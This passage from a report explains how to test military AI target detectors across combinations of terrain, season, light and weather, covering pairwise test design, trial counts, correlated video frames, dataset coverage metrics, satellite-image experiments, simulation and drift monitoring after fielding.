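The manual leaves methods, best practices and common tools for AI testing to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also manages a toolkit for checking projects against the department's ethical principles. The reliability principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses and testing within them, so a programme that follows it should have to state where its detector works. Each test strategy must include a model card, a short document with results in a variety of relevant conditions, but the manual does not require anyone to publish it. A commander could use the card to look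 up a detector's score in snow, if the testers had measured it.

In 2025 the Pentagon added guidebooks on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. The department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

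### From 1,200 combinations to 25

Even a modest list of conditions produces many combinations. Suppose an evaluator distinguishes five terrains (desert, grassland, forest, town and mountain), four seasons, four light levels, five types of weather (clear, overcast, rain, fog and snowfall) and three target states (moving, parked and camouflaged). That gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 1,200 combinations. A few, such as snowfall in a desert in summer, hardly ever occur, but most of the rest are possible.

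Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, covers every pair of values instead of every full combination. The list contains 175 pairs, such as forest with fog or winter with parked. Each test combines five values and so covers ten pairs. At least 25 tests are necessary, because each of the five terrains must be tested with each of the five weather conditions.

Twenty-five are also enough. Number the terrains T and the weathers W from 0 to 4, test every pairing of the two, and set the other values by

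season = (T + W) mod 5, light = (T + 2W) mod 5, target state = (T + 3W) mod 5

where "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5. Terrain 3 in weather 4, for example, gets season 2, light level 1 and target state 0. Where the formula gives a number beyond the end of a list, the evaluator picks any value from that list. Replacing impossible combinations may add a few tests.

One of the 25 tests combines forest with fog, so a detector that fails whenever the two occur together will fail that test. The tests could miss a failure that occurs only when three values combine, such as a parked vehicle in forest at twilight. The list contains 723 such triples, and 25 tests cover at most 250 of them. Covering them all takes at least 100 tests.

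### How many trials each combination needs

One test per combination can find a fault in ordinary software, which fails every time it meets the same input. A detector might find 80% of tanks in one setting and 60% in another, and one picture from each cannot show the difference. The number of independent trials n needed to estimate a detection rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

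n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

For a rate of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or 62 trials.

| Plan | Combinations | Trials at 62 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 25 | 1,550 |
| Every triple | At least 100 | At least 6,200 |
| Every combination | 1,200 | 74,400 |

An army that only wants an average for each condition, such as a terrain or season, can run far fewer trials. Each condition appears in at least five of the 25 tests, so 13 trials per test, or 325 in all, give at least 65 trials for every condition. But the margin of error for a single combination of conditions would then be about 22 percentage points, too wide to confirm a suspected problem with forest in fog. Comparing two conditions also takes more data than estimating the rate for one. With 62 trials in snow and 62 on bare ground, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error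 of about 14 points, and reducing it to 10 takes 123 trials in each.

### Why video frames are not separate trials

A one-minute video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 pictures of the same tank, from nearly the same angle and in the same light. If a bush hides its turret in one frame, it probably does in the next. Statisticians allow for this with the correlation ρ between the results of two frames from one video. The number of independent trials that n frames are worth is

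n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ρ at 0.5, the 1,800 frames give only as much information as two independent trials. A longer video would not help, because the effective number of trials can never exceed 1/ρ. An evaluator who counted every frame as a separate trial would report a detection rate of 80% with a margin of error under 2 points, which is far too narrow for two trials.

Whether passes count as independent samples also depends on the claim. If the crew moves the vehicles between passes, sixty-two passes may be a fair sample of one snowy morning. But they include only one snow depth and one sun position, so a claim about winter needs data from many different days.

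*Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) describes how researchers reduced 40,718 frames from a marina to 2,402. The cameras had recorded the same berths repeatedly. The researchers matched each frame with the nearest hourly weather report and labelled it day, night or transition, with transition covering the half-hour either side of sunrise and sunset. They then sorted the frames into groups and kept a limited, varied selection from each, though the resulting set still covers only one marina.

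The Department of Defense manual prohibits common instances in training and test data, but neighbouring frames can still be split between the two because they are technically different instances. Assigning whole flights or whole sites to either training or testing is safer.

### Measuring what a dataset covers

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted combinatorial testing to machine learning by counting which combinations of values appear in a dataset. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the formal definitions. If D is a dataset and U the set of all valid combinations, the coverage of groups of t values is

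CC_t(D) = |D^t| / |U^t|

where the bars mean "number of" and D^t is the set of t-value groups that appear in D. With t at 2, the groups are pairs. To compare a training set S with a deployment set T, they use set-difference coverage:

SDCC_t(T \ S) = |T^t \ S^t| / |T^t|

This is the share of groups in the deployment data that never appear in the training data. It is 0 if the training data includes all of them and 1 if it includes none.

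Suppose the training images show desert and grassland from spring to autumn, in every combination of light level, target state and weather except snowfall. They contain 101 of the 175 pairs, a coverage of 58%. The army plans to operate in grassland and forest in winter, in clear, overcast or snowy weather. That deployment involves 65 pairs, of which 30 are missing from the training images, so the set difference is 30/65, or 0.46. The calculation also lists the missing pairs, which all involve winter, forest or snowfall, and this shows which images to collect. In the opposite direction, 66 of the 101 training pairs are absent from the deployment, a set difference of 0.65, but training on these extra conditions does the model little harm.

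A pair of conditions counts as covered whether it appears in one image or ten thousand, although a network seldom learns much from a single image. Lanus and Freeman (2025) acknowledge this in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* and describe early work on also counting how often each pair appears. DataEval's *Coverage* describes another approach, which marks an image as uncovered if the dataset holds too few similar ones. This approach can reveal a shortage of a kind of image that nobody thought to record as a category.

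Coverage also depends on which conditions are listed. An evaluator who had drawn up the list above before the war in Ukraine would have reported full coverage of target states even with no pictures of tanks with their turrets blown off.

### Tests on satellite images of aircraft

The best-known test of the measure uses small satellite images from California, a quarter of which show an aircraft. In *ATTL*, Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a network on 21,151 images from the south of the state. It was 98% accurate there and 92% accurate on 10,849 images from the north. A network trained on the northern images showed no such drop in the south.

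The images came with no record of season, hour or weather, so the researchers calculated twelve values from the pixels, such as average redness and the variation in brightness, and sorted each into three levels. Combining each level with the label "plane" or "no plane" gave 72 possible pairs, of which the northern images contained 67 and the southern ones 60. Eight of the northern pairs were missing from the southern images, a set difference of 0.12, and one southern pair was missing from the northern images (0.02).

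The set difference was therefore larger in the direction where accuracy fell. This is encouraging, but there are only two observations, and the values describe colour and brightness rather than terrain or weather.

Ahamed and colleagues also used the list of missing combinations to choose northern images for retraining. They compared this with adding the same number of northern images chosen at random.

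| Northern images added | Accuracy, chosen by coverage | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 240 | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| 395 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 758 | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| 879 | 97.1% | 96.2% |

Adding 395 images chosen by coverage gave a better score than adding 879 chosen at random. However, Ahamed and colleagues removed the added images from the test set, so selection by coverage took out every image with an unfamiliar combination, while random selection left nearly all of them in. If the network in the third row, retrained on randomly chosen images, got just under half of the unfamiliar images wrong, this alone would explain its lower score. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest keeping some of the unfamiliar images for testing.

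Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) report a later experiment with real conditions in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a presentation that shares its title with the 2022 paper. They used RarePlanes, the collection of satellite images of airfields. For each new detector, they withheld one combination of conditions from the training images and kept the number of images constant. They then compared the detector's results on test images with and without that combination. The table gives p-values, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if withholding the combination had no effect.

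| Condition withheld | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Pixel size | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Season | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Viewing angle | 0.64 | 0.24 |

A biome is a broad natural zone, such as desert or temperate forest. Lanus and Freeman conclude that biome, hour and pixel size affected both measures, while season affected only recall. However, making ten comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, and under a common correction that requires a p-value below 0.005, only biome and hour remain significant. The p-values also do not measure how many points the detector lost. The experiment is still a useful model for military testers because it shows which conditions to include in a test before anyone pays for flights to cover them.

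### Simulation, flights and archives

Simulation is the cheapest way to fill gaps in coverage. At one image per second, a simulator could produce 62 pictures of each of the 1,200 combinations in under 21 hours. Simulation can also help find the conditions in which a detector fails. In *AutoODD* (2025), a language model chooses a time of day, sky, background, season and weather, and software generates a matching picture to test an aeroplane detector. In one run, most failures came in heavy rain and fog, so the language model next chose heavy rain at twilight over an industrial area in summer, and the detector failed again.

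A failure on a generated picture needs to be confirmed by a real test, since the generator may have drawn the aeroplane badly. An army could check its simulator by also simulating the 25 combinations it tested in the field. If the simulated detection rates matched the real ones, the simulated results for the other 1,175 combinations would be more trustworthy.

In a captive-carry flight, an aircraft carries a missile's or drone's sensor and software past real targets without launching the weapon. This gives real images at realistic speeds and angles, but it is slow. At ten usable passes per flight, the 1,550 trials for the pairs would take 155 flights, and all 1,200 combinations would take 7,440 flights. The crews would also have to wait for fog and snow.

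*Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (2025) addresses the cost of collecting images with a method that chooses which condition to sample next. A statistical model estimates how a detector would improve with more images from each condition. In a trial on RarePlanes, the researchers started with 100 images and added 50 at a time until they had 1,000. They compared the method with fixed recipes, such as making half of every batch snowy or keeping snow at its natural share of 10%. The method needs no preset share, which helps when nobody yet knows how hard snow is for a particular detector.

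No military field campaign appears to have published detection rates for planned combinations of terrain, season, light and weather. Lincoln Laboratory's radar tests compared two kinds of ground, and the smoke trials varied the obscurant, but neither covered the seasons.

Archived imagery covers past winters, and evaluators can use weather records to sort it by condition, as the marina researchers did. It suits false-alarm tests especially well, since most of it shows ordinary ground. To measure detection rates, evaluators need archived images that contain known targets at known positions. Clear days are probably overrepresented, since customers seldom pay for cloudy images. Developers may also have already trained their models on the archived images.

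### Limits on permitted conditions

An army can also forbid the use of a detector where nobody has tested it. The presentation by Lanus and colleagues considers a desert-trained model needed for an Arctic mission. If the model covers the mission's conditions well enough, the operators use it. If another model covers them better, they switch. Otherwise, the software alerts people to supervise the model more closely in conditions it doesn't cover, or engineers collect or generate images of those conditions and train it further.

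Broad limits are easy to follow but rule out many conditions. Forbidding one light level and one type of weather, such as all dark nights and all snowfall, removes 480 of the 1,200 combinations. Forbidding only the pair of winter and forest removes 60. The narrower rule keeps more of the detector's usefulness, but it requires evidence that the problem comes from winter and forest together rather than from either alone.

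A limit also has to refer to something that a crew or a computer can check. A crew can use a weather report to check whether visibility is above 3 kilometres, but not whether a valley contains too many tractors. An opponent who learns the limits can move on days when the detector is switched off, so a permanent ban on using it in snow is a poor substitute for training it on winter images. Closer human supervision is only a partial answer, as it was for SAIP's analysts.

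### Monitoring after fielding

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to enable timely detection of data drift, a change in the images that a system receives. They must also support monitoring of fielded systems, including automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. Set-difference coverage could provide one such alert without labelled vehicles. The software would record the terrain, season, light and weather of each flight and warn the operator of any pair of conditions absent from the training images. The warning would show only that the pair was new. The detector might still work well in those conditions, and it might fail in familiar ones for other reasons.

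Measuring accuracy in the field requires people to check the images. Analysts can easily count false alarms because they see every box the detector draws, but to count missed vehicles they must search the rest of the imagery. At the density assumed earlier for Ukraine, they would have to search about 310 square kilometres by eye to find the 62 vehicles needed for one estimate in one combination of conditions.
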